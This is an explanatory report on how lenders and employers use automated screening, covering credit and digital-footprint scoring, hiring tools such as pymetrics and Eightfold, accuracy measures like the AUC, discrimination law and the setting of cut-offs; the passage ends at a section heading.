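# Automated Screening of Loan and Job Applications: How It Works, What Audits Find and Which Rules Apply

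## How machines screen loan and job applications

Automated screening is the use of software to score, rank, flag or reject loan or job applicants, either before a person looks at the application or without human review. Lenders have used statistical formulas to score borrowers since the 1950s. Employers adopted automated screening later, as online applications brought in more CVs than recruiters could read. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone without a degree. Others use a model fitted to data on past applicants, or a language model that can process the text of a CV and answer questions about it. In this report, "screening system" covers all of these, and "vendor" means a company that sells one to lenders or employers.

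### A loan application

Suppose a nurse asks an online lender for $6,000 over three years. In a typical application, she states her income, employer, rent and the purpose of the loan, and the lender asks a credit bureau for her file. A credit bureau collects reports from lenders on who has borrowed, how much, and whether they paid on time. It usually also supplies a credit bureau score, a number it computes mainly from that record. Some lenders also look at the applicant's digital profile, which is data from her devices, the websites she uses, her phone records, or her social media and professional networking accounts. Part of that profile is her digital footprint, the traces she leaves by visiting the lender's site and registering, which show her type of device and email provider.

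Each source has a weakness. An applicant can misstate her income, so lenders check it against payslips or bank statements. Bureau records are harder to fake, but someone who has hardly ever borrowed has a thin file, a credit record with too little history for a reliable score. The main appeal of a digital profile is that nearly anyone with a phone has one. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), Nouran Youssef and Karim Mouaffak of the Arab Monetary Fund argue that such data can open credit to small firms and informal workers whom conventional lenders underserve. They add that biased or incomplete data can exclude the same people again.

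To turn these inputs into a score, the lender needs a target, the past outcome that the model has to predict. It takes thousands of loans that have run their course and marks each one as repaid or defaulted, using its own definition of default (three months behind at any point in the first year, for example). A model fitted to those loans gives the nurse a score of 0.81, an estimated 81% chance that she repays. The lender's cut-off for acceptance is 0.75, so she gets the loan. Someone who scores 0.74 is rejected, and US law would then require the lender to send a notice with its reasons. The lender chose the cut-off and could have set it at 0.70 with the same data and model.

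### A job application

Hiring systems also have inputs, a target, a score and a cut-off. A real example comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from the vendor pymetrics. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

An applicant to one of these employers fills in a form and then plays 12 or 16 short games on the pymetrics site. The games measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning ability. These measurements are the model's inputs, and they are test results, which the nurse did not supply. To define the model's target, the employer picks at least 50 people who already hold the job. Pymetrics uses measurements of their play as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. The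 model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.5 the output is "recommend", and below it the output is "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications get "do not recommend". Pymetrics keeps the measurements and reuses them for 330 days, so a person who applies for another job in that time is scored on the same play.

Other vendors start from the CV. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written by four employees of the vendor Eightfold, describes a model that compares a CV with a job description and returns a match score from 1 to 5. The software first removes the candidate's name, location and phone number. The employees tested the model on about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate and a job, to see whether it could predict which candidates had reached at least an on-site interview, an offer or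 a hire. They used the median score as the cut-off.

A lender that fits a model to defaults may produce a flawed model, but it is based on how borrowers' loans turned out. An employer that fits a model to who was interviewed or already holds the job is largely modelling its own past choices, good or bad. A pymetrics client can reduce this problem by using its best performers as the examples, though the employer still judges who is best.

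An employer can use a language model without setting a target for it to predict. Anzenberg and colleagues also tested this approach by giving nine general-purpose models the same stripped CVs and job descriptions, with written criteria such as relevant experience and seniority, and asking for a score. The models used those criteria and their general training instead of a record of past cases.

### Deciding, ranking and flagging

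A lender or employer can use a score to decide on applications, rank them or flag some for review. When the system decides alone, it refuses applications that score below a cut-off without anyone reading them. When it ranks applications, a recruiter reads from the top of the list, and the point where the recruiter stops acts as a cut-off even if none was formally set. When it flags applications, it picks out particular ones for a person to examine. For example, a loan officer might get the files of applicants whose stated income doesn't match their bank statements, while the rest go through the ordinary route.

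In practice these roles overlap. The pymetrics output is formally advice, which some clients see as a red, yellow or green label next to each name and others as five tiers. But the average position drew 2,404 applications, and no hiring team reads that many. Bommasani and colleagues therefore assume that "do not recommend" means rejection. The assumption is reasonable, but they did not see how hiring managers used the recommendations.

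Few hiring managers describe a system that decides alone. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports on a 2026 poll by Resume Genius, a company in the CV business. In the poll, 19% of hiring managers said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The 6% is hard to interpret because a manager who reads only the applications the AI recommends may well count that as human review.

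### How many lenders and employers use them

The best recent figure for lending comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which sampled 203 financial technology firms and 149 traditional institutions. Of the firms that answered, 54% used AI for credit risk and underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms), including 26% that had fully deployed it and 28% that were still piloting or developing it. The combined share was 78% among firms that rated their own use of AI as advanced and 51% among the others. These figures cover financial firms in general, so the share among firms that make loans could be higher.

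Higher figures for the UK cover AI used for any purpose, from fraud checks to drafting emails. In the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The figure rose to 86% in the next round, published in October 2026, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). That round also covered AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 80% of firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The results of that round are self-reported by about 100 firms.

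The often-repeated claim that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank job applicants is broader than what the survey behind it counted. Bommasani and colleagues open their paper with the figure, which they took from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues), a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture.

In January and February 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 senior leaders in the US, the UK and Germany, all at companies with at least 50 employees, so the results don't cover small businesses. Of these employers, 63% used what the report calls a recruitment management system; in the US it was 75%. Fuller and colleagues report that 94% of employers used their system to filter or rank candidates at the start for middle-skills jobs (roughly, those below degree level), and 92% did so for high-skills jobs. These percentages must be shares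 of the employers that had a system, so about 59% of all employers in the survey (94% of 63%) used one to filter or rank candidates for middle-skills jobs. The US figure would be about 70% if the proportion was the same there. The true shares could be somewhat higher, because some employers may have filtered with other software, such as an applicant tracking system.

The question also didn't separate machine learning from simple rules. The filters in the survey included a missing licence, a criminal record and a gap of more than six months in a CV, and a recruiter could set any of these with a tick box. The survey therefore supports the claim that most mid-sized and large US employers were filtering or ranking applicants by software in early 2020, but not the figure of "over 90%". It also provides little evidence about the use of AI.

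A survey that did include questions about AI produced much lower figures. SHRM, a membership body for human resources staff, questioned its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in human resources and 27% used it for recruiting. The share using AI for screening is at most 27%, because recruiting includes other tasks too. In a March 2026 summary of the survey, SHRM (2026) lists writing job adverts among the common uses, along with CV screening and matching candidates to jobs. The data are unweighted, and the report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

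In the Resume Genius poll, nearly 80% of hiring managers used AI. This probably doesn't contradict the lower figures for employers, because the poll asked individual managers, and a manager who has a chatbot draft interview questions uses AI even if the employer has bought nothing. In the SHRM survey, 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more staff used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Because big employers also receive more applications, the share of applications that pass through such a system is likely to be well above the share of employers that have one.

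### Two kinds of error, and the AUC

A screening system can reject someone who would have repaid the loan or done the job well (a wrongful rejection), or accept someone who then defaults or fails at the job (a wrongful acceptance).

Suppose a model scored five borrowers whose loans have since ended. The three who repaid had scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two who defaulted had scores of 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender would have wrongly accepted the defaulter at 0.6 and wrongly rejected the borrower at 0.4, who repaid. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 would prevent only the first error, and lowering it to 0.3 would prevent only the second. No cut-off prevents both, because one defaulter scored higher than a borrower who repaid.

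The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), captures how often that happens. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. Three good loans and two bad ones make six pairs:

- 0.9 beats both 0.6 and 0.2
- 0.7 beats both 0.6 and 0.2
- 0.4 beats 0.2 but loses to 0.6

Five of six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. A tied pair would count as half. Random guessing gives 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

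The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores were halved, the AUC would still be 83%, but the lender would reject everybody if it kept the cut-off at 0.5. A good AUC therefore doesn't show whether the cut-off is sensible or how many errors of each kind the lender makes.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Anzenberg and colleagues report an AUC of 85% for Eightfold's model and 77% for the best of the language models they tested, all of which have since been replaced by newer generations. The 85% means that, given one candidate who reached at least an interview and one who did not, Eightfold's model ranked the first higher 85 times in 100. This measures agreement with recruiters, so a candidate they wrongly passed over still counts as correctly rejected. The data came from Eightfold's own bias audit, so some recruiters may have seen a match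 score before they chose, which would increase the agreement.

Wrongful rejections are harder to count than wrongful approvals. We know how the five loans above turned out because the lender made them. A real applicant who scores 0.4 gets no loan, so nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. Hiring has the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues had data on millions of applications but no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

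### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Lawyers distinguish two ways a screening system can discriminate. The first, disparate treatment, is treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Examples would be a lender that required a score of 0.80 from women and 0.75 from men, or an employer that set its filter to reject anyone over 50.

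Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more and has no adequate justification. In lending, a requirement of five years of credit history in the country applies to everyone but disproportionately excludes recent immigrants. In hiring, 48% of employers surveyed by Fuller and colleagues filtered out middle-skills candidates with a six-month gap in employment. The report notes that such a filter does not distinguish a difficult pregnancy or a sick relative from any other reason for being out of work. Women do most caregiving (about nine in ten Americans working part time to look after children or family were women), so the filter probably removes more women than men. Whether that makes it unlawful depends on how much the selection rates differ and whether the employer can show that the job requires unbroken work. The US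 rule of thumb is that women's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of men's.

A proxy is an input that carries information about a trait the system is not given. Where Black and white families live in different neighbourhoods, a postcode gives a lender's model a good deal of information about race. The standard hiring example is an Amazon tool that became public in 2018. As Anzenberg and colleagues recount, the model had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon could delete that word from the inputs, but deleting proxies in general is much harder because an input can be both a proxy and a useful predictor. For example, the length of a credit history helps to predict repayment, but it also indicates roughly how old the applicant is.

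## Choosing the data for a loan score: online, phone and social profiles

A lender that already buys credit bureau scores has reason to collect other data about its applicants if the data improve the ranking of people who have a bureau score or make it possible to rank people who have none. Researchers usually measure the improvement by comparing three AUCs: one for the bureau score, one for the new data and one for a model that uses both.

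### Ten traces left by furniture buyers

The best-known study, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020), uses about the simplest data a website can collect. It covers 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture retailer between October 2015 and December 2016. The retailer shipped the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a small loan, on average of about €320. A purchase counted as a default if the customer ignored three reminders and the retailer passed the claim to a debt collection agency, typically three and a half months after the order.

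Each customer's digital footprint consisted of ten traces, seven of which appear below with their default rates. The other three are whether the email address contained the customer's name, whether it contained a number, and whether the browser's do-not-track setting was on. The figures cover the 94% of purchases for which the retailer had a bureau score, and 0.94% of these purchases ended in default.

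| Trace | Lower default rate | Higher default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer, 0.74% | Mobile phone, 2.14% |
| Operating system | iOS (Apple), 1.07% | Android, 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online (a paid service), 0.51% | Yahoo, 1.96% |
| Route to the site | Price comparison and similar sites, 0.64% | Paid advert, 1.11% |
| Time of order | 6 p.m. to midnight, 0.85% | Midnight to 6 a.m., 1.97% |
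| Name and address | Typed with capitals, 0.84% | Typed in lower case, 2.14% |
| Email address | Right first time, 0.88% | Mistyped at first, 5.09% |

For comparison, the default rate was 2.12% in the fifth of customers with the worst bureau scores and 0.39% in the fifth with the best. Some single traces split customers about as widely as the bureau score did, although only about 1% of customers mistyped their email address. Some pairs of traces split customers even more widely, with default rates of 0.36% for Mac users with a T-Online address and 4.30% for Android users with a Yahoo address.

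The bureau score had an AUC of 68.3%, the digital footprint 69.6% and the two together 73.6%. The footprint's 1.3-point lead is weak evidence that it predicts better than the bureau score, because the lead shrank to 0.1 points when Berg and colleagues fitted the models on the first five months and tested them on the last five. The gain from combining the two held up in that test, with an AUC of 73.9% against 69.1% for the bureau score alone. The gain is large because the two rankings are only weakly correlated (about 10%), so each can correct the other's errors.

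A gain of about five points is useful but not enormous. Berg and colleagues cite two studies of German banks in which the bank's internal rating, which uses what the bank knows about the customer, beat the bureau score by 8.8 and 11.9 points. The retailer gained roughly half as much from data that cost almost nothing to collect.

### Who gained credit and who lost it

The retailer let customers pay by invoice only if their predicted default rate was 10% or less. It based this cut-off on its profit margin because it couldn't charge risky customers a higher price. With a margin of €10 on a €100 order, for example, the retailer earns €90 from nine paid invoices and loses the €90 cost of the goods on one unpaid invoice.

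The retailer started using the digital footprint on 19 October 2015. It already had the credit bureau score for orders above about €1,100 and for customers whom a basic identity and bankruptcy check couldn't find, so only the footprint was new for this group. Berg and colleagues compared the six weeks before and after the change. The group's default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%, or by 36% (the paper reports 42%, which doesn't match its own figures). The share of customers offered an invoice rose only slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%. The comparison has no control group, but defaults did not fall in the same way over the same weeks a year later.

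Berg and colleagues describe the result as a reshuffle in which people with a low bureau score and a good footprint gained credit, while people with a middling score and a poor footprint lost it. But in the third of customers with the lowest bureau scores, the share offered an invoice fell from 31.6% to 27.5%, so this group lost on balance. The share rose from 85.2% to 87.7% in the middle third and stayed at about 10% among customers with no score.

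The footprint may still have helped that last group. Before the change, the retailer picked these customers by neighbourhood, and 11.65% of them defaulted. Afterwards, 6.44% did. The retailer told Berg and colleagues that it couldn't have kept lending at the earlier default rate, so without the footprint these customers would probably have got no credit.

### Phone records and apps

A phone company has far more data on a customer than a furniture shop does. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) used data from a South American telecom that moved 7,068 customers from prepaid phones to monthly bills. This gave each customer about $30 of credit a month, and 11% defaulted, meaning they were more than 15 days late. The telecom had records of the times, durations and phone mast locations of each person's calls and texts before the switch,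 but not their content. Björkegren and Grissen turned these records into about 5,500 measures, such as whether a person's phone use followed a monthly cycle, which might indicate a regular salary.

The telecom wanted to learn how risky different customers were, so it chose people from across the range of bureau records, including some with none. The study therefore has repayment data on many people whom an ordinary lender would have refused.

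For customers with a bureau file, usually a thin one, models using bureau data had AUCs of 51% to 57%, barely better than guessing. Models using phone records reached 61% to 76%, but the upper end of that range is misleading because repayment varied from week to week and the standard models had partly learned what happened in particular weeks. When Björkegren and Grissen fitted them on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, one model's AUC fell from 76% to 60% and another's from 71% to 63%. Models that compared customers only with others from the same week were steadier, scoring 59% and 64% on the later customers, against 55% to 58% for bureau data. A lender always applies its model to later customers, so it should expect phone records to improve on bureau data by a few points rather than twenty.

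A lending app can collect even more data than a telecom because it runs on the applicant's phone. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) analysed 417,578 applications to an Indian app between 2016 and 2018. Slides for an earlier talk, *Fintech and Credit Scoring for the Millennial Generation* (2019), identify the lender as CASHe. CASHe lent salaried young people between $141 and $2,816 for up to six months, and about 13.5% of the loans defaulted. With the applicant's permission, the app recorded which other apps were on the phone, the number of contacts, calls and texts, and the operating system.

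Several of these details were associated with default. Borrowers without a banking or investment app were about 50% more likely to default than those with one, and borrowers with a dating app were 30% more likely than those without. iPhone owners had about half the odds of default of Android users, and a gap remained after accounting for salary.

Together, though, the apps and simple counts added little to the bureau score, raising the AUC from about 59% to 60.8%. The improvement came from the call logs. Among borrowers with logs, adding these and the other phone data to the bureau score raised the AUC from 58.4% to 66%. Defaulters tended to concentrate their calls on fewer people and to miss more of the calls they received. A machine-learning model fitted to call logs had an AUC of 74% on loans not used to fit it, compared with 59% for one fitted to borrowers' income, spending and account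 activity. The paper reports some figures inconsistently (it gives the AUC of one model as both 61% and 72%), so the ranking of the data sources is more reliable than the exact numbers. The journal version (Alok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022, *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring*) also concludes that phone data can substitute for traditional credit scores.

*The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction* (Lu, Zhang and Li, 2019) uses data that very few researchers can get, from a lender that approved applicants without screening them. For three weeks in December 2017, a Chinese microlender picked 40% of its applicants at random and lent to all of them. Of the 5,214 borrowers, 59% defaulted, and the lender lost an average of about $109 per loan.

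Lu and colleagues then tested how well different types of data predicted the share of instalments each person repaid. Conventional data, such as age, income, education and past microloans, explained 12% of the variation. Online shopping records explained 21%, and phone use and location combined explained 79%. Adding shopping records to the phone data made almost no difference.

The 79% is hard to believe. It is far out of line with the modest AUCs in the other studies, and job loss and illness alone should make repayment less predictable than that. It also seems inconsistent with Lu and colleagues' own estimate that choosing borrowers by phone data would have raised the lender's profit by only about 15% compared with conventional data, which didn't include a bureau score. The experiment is good evidence that phone data beat shopping data for this lender, but other lenders shouldn't expect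 anything close to the same accuracy.

### Friends, posts and the wording of a request

Lending researchers began studying social data before phone data. *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep* (Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan, 2013) examines Prosper, a US website where individuals lend to each other. Borrowers with friends on the site were more likely to get a loan, paid lower interest and defaulted less often. The size of these differences depended on who the friends were and what roles they played on the site.

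A simple count of connections may be much less useful. In the Indian data, borrowers who repaid had more phone contacts than defaulters but fewer connections on social platforms, and borrowers who logged in through Facebook were 9% more likely to default. In the Chinese experiment, posts and followers on the microblogging site Weibo predicted repayment, but only 31% of borrowers had an account.

Scoring people by their friends also gives them a reason to choose different friends. Wei, Yildirim and colleagues studied this effect mathematically in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (2016). In their models, people who want a better score form fewer ties and stick to others like themselves, which may make the scores more accurate but leaves society more divided. Björkegren and Grissen left out the identities of the people each customer called because they were reluctant to let a person's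 contacts affect their chance of a loan. The EU's new consumer credit rules bar lenders from using social network data to assess borrowers.

Lenders can also use the text of a loan request. Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein analysed more than 120,000 requests on Prosper in *When Words Sweat* (2019) and found that adding the wording to the usual financial data improved predictions of default. People who later defaulted were more likely to mention God, family or hardship, or to plead for help. A lender that used this finding would give people lower scores for mentioning their religion or their children. The wording probably predicts default less well now, because anyone can ask a language model to write the request.

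### The case for borrowers with thin files

People with no credit history often cannot get a loan unless the lender scores them on phone data. This is the main argument for using such data, and there is decent evidence that the scores work for these people. At the German retailer, the footprint had an AUC of 68.4% for customers without a bureau score and 68.8% for those with one, when tested on cases not used to fit the model. Björkegren and Grissen also found about the same accuracy with and without a bureau file.

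They then calculated that if the telecom had used the bureau's data to pick the safer half of customers with a file, 9.7% of those picked would have defaulted. If it had accepted the customers without a file whose phone scores were as good as those of the safer half, 6.6% would have defaulted. These figures come from real repayments, because the telecom had given credit to all of these people.

The Indian study makes a bolder claim on weaker evidence. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to borrowers the lender had approved, then applied it to applicants it had refused. With a cut-off of 10% predicted risk of default, the lender would have accepted 36% of the refused applicants who had no bureau score and 42% of those who had one. With a 1% cut-off, it would have accepted 14% and 22%. There are no repayments to check these predictions against, and the lender may have refused some applicants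 for good reasons that don't appear in the data, such as a payslip that looked forged.

The Chinese experiment doesn't have this gap, because the lender approved everyone in the sample. Lu and colleagues found that models using phone, shopping and social data accepted more people with low incomes, less education and homes in poorer regions than models using conventional data did.

These studies provide less evidence about the very poor. CASHe's customers earned about three times the median income in India. The South American telecom picked people who used their phones more than average, although a simulation suggested that accuracy would start to fall only for people spending around $1 a month.

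A more accurate score also doesn't necessarily lead to more lending. The German retailer used its better ranking to halve defaults among customers without a bureau score, but didn't offer credit to more of them. A first small loan can still help a borrower by starting a credit record, if the lender reports repayments to the bureau. But the record can also start with a missed payment. The South American telecom reported customers who didn't pay, and for many of them this would have been the first entry in their file.

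### Borrowers can change what the lender scores

People can improve a bureau score by paying their debts on time, which is what lenders want. Someone who learns that a lender marks down addresses typed in lower case can start using capitals without becoming any more likely to repay. At the German retailer, the traces that cost no money to change had an AUC of 67.4%, compared with 61.0% for those that did, such as owning an Apple device or paying for email. Much of the footprint's value therefore came from details that customers could fake for free. The footprint stayed accurate over the 14 months of the study, but few customers can have known that the retailer was scoring it.

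Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested what happens when people do know. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid cash instead. In some weeks the app offered people money for changing one behaviour, for example 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent. In other weeks it offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as high earners based on their phone use.

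In response to the simple offers, people increased their texts more readily than their calls, and their outgoing calls and texts more readily than incoming ones, which depend on someone else. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

When participants could see how the scoring rule worked, the accuracy of ordinary models fell by 23% on average. Accuracy falls because people change their behavior by different amounts. If everybody sent 50 extra texts, the ranking would stay the same and the lender could subtract 50 from each count. In practice, some people send 200 extra and others none, so the count starts to reflect who is trying to manipulate their score.

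Björkegren and colleagues designed a method that allows for this in advance. Suppose a score gives one behaviour, x, a weight b. If the cost of each further change in that behaviour rises steadily at a rate c, a person who knows the rule will move from x to x + b/c. An ordinary model fits b to the original x, whereas their method fits b to x + b/c, using the costs they estimated from the simple offers. It therefore tends to give less weight to behaviour that is easy to change. With this method, revealing the rule reduced accuracy by only about 8%.

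These numbers should be applied to credit with caution, because the models were built to predict traits such as income and intelligence, and predicted them poorly even before anyone gamed them (phone use explained about 2% of the variation in income). The ranking of behaviours by how hard they are to fake should apply to credit better. It suggests that CASHe's call logs would be harder to fake than its list of apps, since anybody can install a banking app and delete a dating app before applying.

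Keeping the formula secret slows gaming, but it makes it harder to give refused applicants useful reasons. Borrowers also work out for themselves what lenders look for. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which raising one's loan limit was among the five most common reasons for saving in a digital account. This kind of gaming may be harmless, because a borrower with savings really is a better risk.

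### What the data stand in for

Owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income, according to research that Berg and colleagues cite. A lender may legitimately consider income, but it could ask for a payslip instead. The greater worry is that such data acts as a proxy for age, sex or ethnicity.

The German results are fairly reassuring on age and sex. When Berg and colleagues added age, sex, region and the type of purchase to their model, the weights on the footprint barely changed, so the footprint was more than a proxy for age and sex. Device type and operating system were also less closely related to age than the bureau score was. The footprint could still harm a protected group, since a useful predictor can lead to more refusals in one group. The study had no data on ethnicity.

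The footprint replaced a score for the customer's neighbourhood, which is a cruder proxy than an email provider. In the Chinese experiment, however, the most important predictor was the average disposable income of the borrower's city. A lender that adds phone location to its model may therefore end up scoring customers by neighbourhood again.

Phone data can reveal traits that a lender never meant to collect. CASHe's lender wanted to know whether an applicant had a banking app, but a full list of apps may also show that the person is pregnant, has diabetes or reads the Quran every day. Björkegren and Grissen suggest using less sensitive measures and passing only the final score to the lender. This protects privacy but makes it harder for the lender to notice when the score depends on a proxy for such a trait.

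### From small loans to large ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small, short loans, such as a €320 invoice, a $30 phone bill and CASHe loans averaging $312. Defaults on these loans may have different causes from defaults on a car loan or a mortgage. Some of the retailer's customers were fraudsters, who tend to use email addresses with numbers in them, although excluding fraud hardly changed the AUC. Others presumably bought on impulse late at night. Over five years, losing a job or getting divorced is likely to matter more, and the time of day when someone places an order may do little to predict either. The telecom also had a special advantage because it could cut off the phone of anyone who didn't pay.

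In an indirect test, Berg and colleagues looked at 17,646 cases in which a customer returned and the retailer had a newer bureau score. If the footprint had predicted a default rate one percentage point higher than the bureau score did, the bureau score later fell by about 0.3 points on its 100-point scale, after adjusting for the starting score. Bureau scores predict defaults on ordinary bank loans, so the footprint probably contains some information about those loans too. But the test covers only customers who returned, and it doesn't show how much a bank would gain from adding a footprint to the income and account data it already has.

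For larger loans, payment records look more promising than device types. In *Beyond the Bureau*, Rishabh linked the electronic payment histories of small Indian businesses to their loans from traditional banks. The payment data improved on bureau data in predicting late repayment by about as much as the lender's informal knowledge of the borrower did. This result is less surprising than the one for device types, since a firm's takings are obviously connected to its ability to repay.

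The loans in the footprint and phone studies date from 2018 or earlier, and a Yahoo address or an Android phone may not indicate the same thing about a borrower today. A lender that wants to use such data needs to test it on its own recent loans and repeat the test as habits change.

### Which lenders have used such data

Lenders' use of digital profiles spread quickly in countries with few credit bureau records. M-Shwari, launched in Kenya in 2012, scored borrowers on their use of mobile money, and Björkegren and Grissen counted more than 68 similar products by 2019. By then, 27% of Kenyans had taken out a digital loan. The South American telecom also adopted a scoring system much like the one Björkegren and Grissen had tested.

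In about 2018, Berg and colleagues listed companies that used online, phone and social data. The Swedish payment company Klarna used the time of day in its scores, and said that it collected the email provider, device type and operating system to decide which payment methods to offer. Branch, a lender in Africa, looked at the grammar of text messages and the timing of calls. LenddoEFL, a scoring company for emerging markets, used browser data and battery life. The Chinese scoring company Sesame Credit used social networks and online behaviour.

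The list describes that period, not current practice. Kreditech, a German company that processed up to 20,000 pieces of data per application, later renamed itself Monedo and filed for insolvency in 2020. CASHe's most useful input became a legal problem in 2022, when India's central bank told lending apps to stop reading call logs.

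## Setting the target, the cut-off and the price of a loan

A lender that has estimated each applicant's chance of default still has to decide how much risk to accept. That depends on what it earns from a good loan and loses on a bad one. Let G be the gain on a repaid loan (interest and fees, minus the cost of funding and running it) and L the loss on a default. If an applicant's chance of default is p, the lender makes (1 − p)G − pL on average. Lending pays when this is above zero:

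- (1 − p)G > pL
- G > p(G + L)
- p < G/(G + L)

If a lender gains $120 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default, the break-even cut-off is a default probability of 120/720, or 16.7%. The lender makes money only if more than five loans are repaid for every default.

The nurse's lender accepted applicants with scores of 0.75 or higher, so it took on default risks of up to 25%. At a 25% risk, a lender breaks even if a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, for example $3,600 against $1,200 on her $6,000 loan. The same calculation gives the German furniture retailer's 10% limit, with a gain of €10 and a loss of €90.

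### Moving the cut-off

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the loan with G = $120 and L = $600. They fall into five groups of 200, with default risks of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and the predictions are right on average.

| Highest risk accepted | Loans | Defaults | Wrongful rejections | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 30 | 470 | $26,400 |
| 15% | 600 | 60 | 300 | $28,800 |
| 20% | 800 | 100 | 140 | $24,000 |
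| 30% | 1,000 | 160 | 0 | $4,800 |

Profit peaks when the lender accepts the 15% group and refuses the 20% group, as the formula predicts. At that cut-off, the lender still turns away 300 of the 840 people who would have repaid. Also accepting the 20% group would give loans to 160 more of them at a cost of $4,800, or $30 for each of them. It would also add 40 defaults, which hurt those borrowers as well as the lender.

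Many lenders use a cruder cut-off, a minimum credit bureau score. The 2022 slides for *Invisible Primes*, by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, list minimums for personal loans of 660 at Marcus and SunTrust and 680 at SoFi. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy US mortgages from lenders, required at least 620. They dropped the minimum from their automated checks in December 2025, according to the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group critical of the change. Their software now assesses low-scoring applicants on the rest of the application.

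### What a higher price changes

A lender that can charge more can accept more risk. Rearranging the formula shows that it needs a gain of pL/(1 − p) from a borrower with default risk p. With a loss of $600, the required gain is $67 at a risk of 10%, $150 at 20% and $257 at 30%. A lender that sets prices by risk can therefore offer an expensive loan to someone a fixed-price lender would refuse.

This only works up to a point. Many countries cap interest rates. Higher instalments are also harder to pay, so p rises along with G. Safer applicants may also go to a cheaper lender.

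The amount the lender recovers after a default can matter as much as the price. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) estimates profits by assuming an average loan of $375 with a 17.33% charge. A lender that recovers nothing after a default breaks even on such a loan at a default risk of 14.8%. Recovering half of what the borrower owes doubles the break-even risk to 29.5%.

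### What counts as a bad loan

The cut-off also depends on what the model predicts. Most lenders count a loan as bad once the borrower falls a certain number of days behind. US credit scores typically use 90 days.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) show how much this choice matters. They linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages and household characteristics. Within two years of applying, 20.3% of approved mortgage applicants had fallen at least 30 days behind on some debt, but only 9.5% had fallen 90 days behind.

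A 30-day target gives a model twice as many bad cases to learn from, but many of them are people who forgot a card payment. Fewer than three in ten of the approved applicants who fell 30 days behind on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 42% of those who fell 90 days behind. But the 90-day measure picked up only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage, while the 30-day measure picked up 56%.

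A target based on days overdue also ignores how much money the lender loses. If one borrower stops paying after two of 36 instalments and another after 30, both count as defaults, but the first costs the lender far more. A lender can instead train a model to predict losses, or profit, which also includes interest and fees. But a profit target can favour people who regularly pay late fees, and it goes out of date whenever the lender changes its prices. A simpler approach is to predict default and account for the amounts of money in G and L.

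### Nobody sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid

A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepted, so its next model is trained on people selected using the previous model and may be badly wrong about everyone else.

Kozodoi and colleagues could measure this problem because Monedo, the online lender formerly called Kreditech, had made 1,967 small loans in Spain to applicants chosen at random. Of these, 66% went bad (at least three months overdue), compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo made in the ordinary way.

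Testing a model only on accepted applicants gives a misleading result. At Monedo, the AUC in the random sample was around 80%, and the AUC measured only on accepted applicants was typically off by about 12 percentage points. In a simulation, a lender that looked only at accepted applicants expected about 1% of its new loans to go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

The same problem has come up in a dispute over US mortgage scores. VantageScore claimed that its 4.0 score identified up to 49% more mortgage defaults than the older Classic FICO score. The National Taxpayers Union reports that analysts at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adjusted the comparison for selection bias and inconsistent methods. Selection bias could well matter because lenders had long used FICO scores to choose borrowers. Many of the people FICO rated worst never got a mortgage, which makes FICO look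 less useful than it was.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

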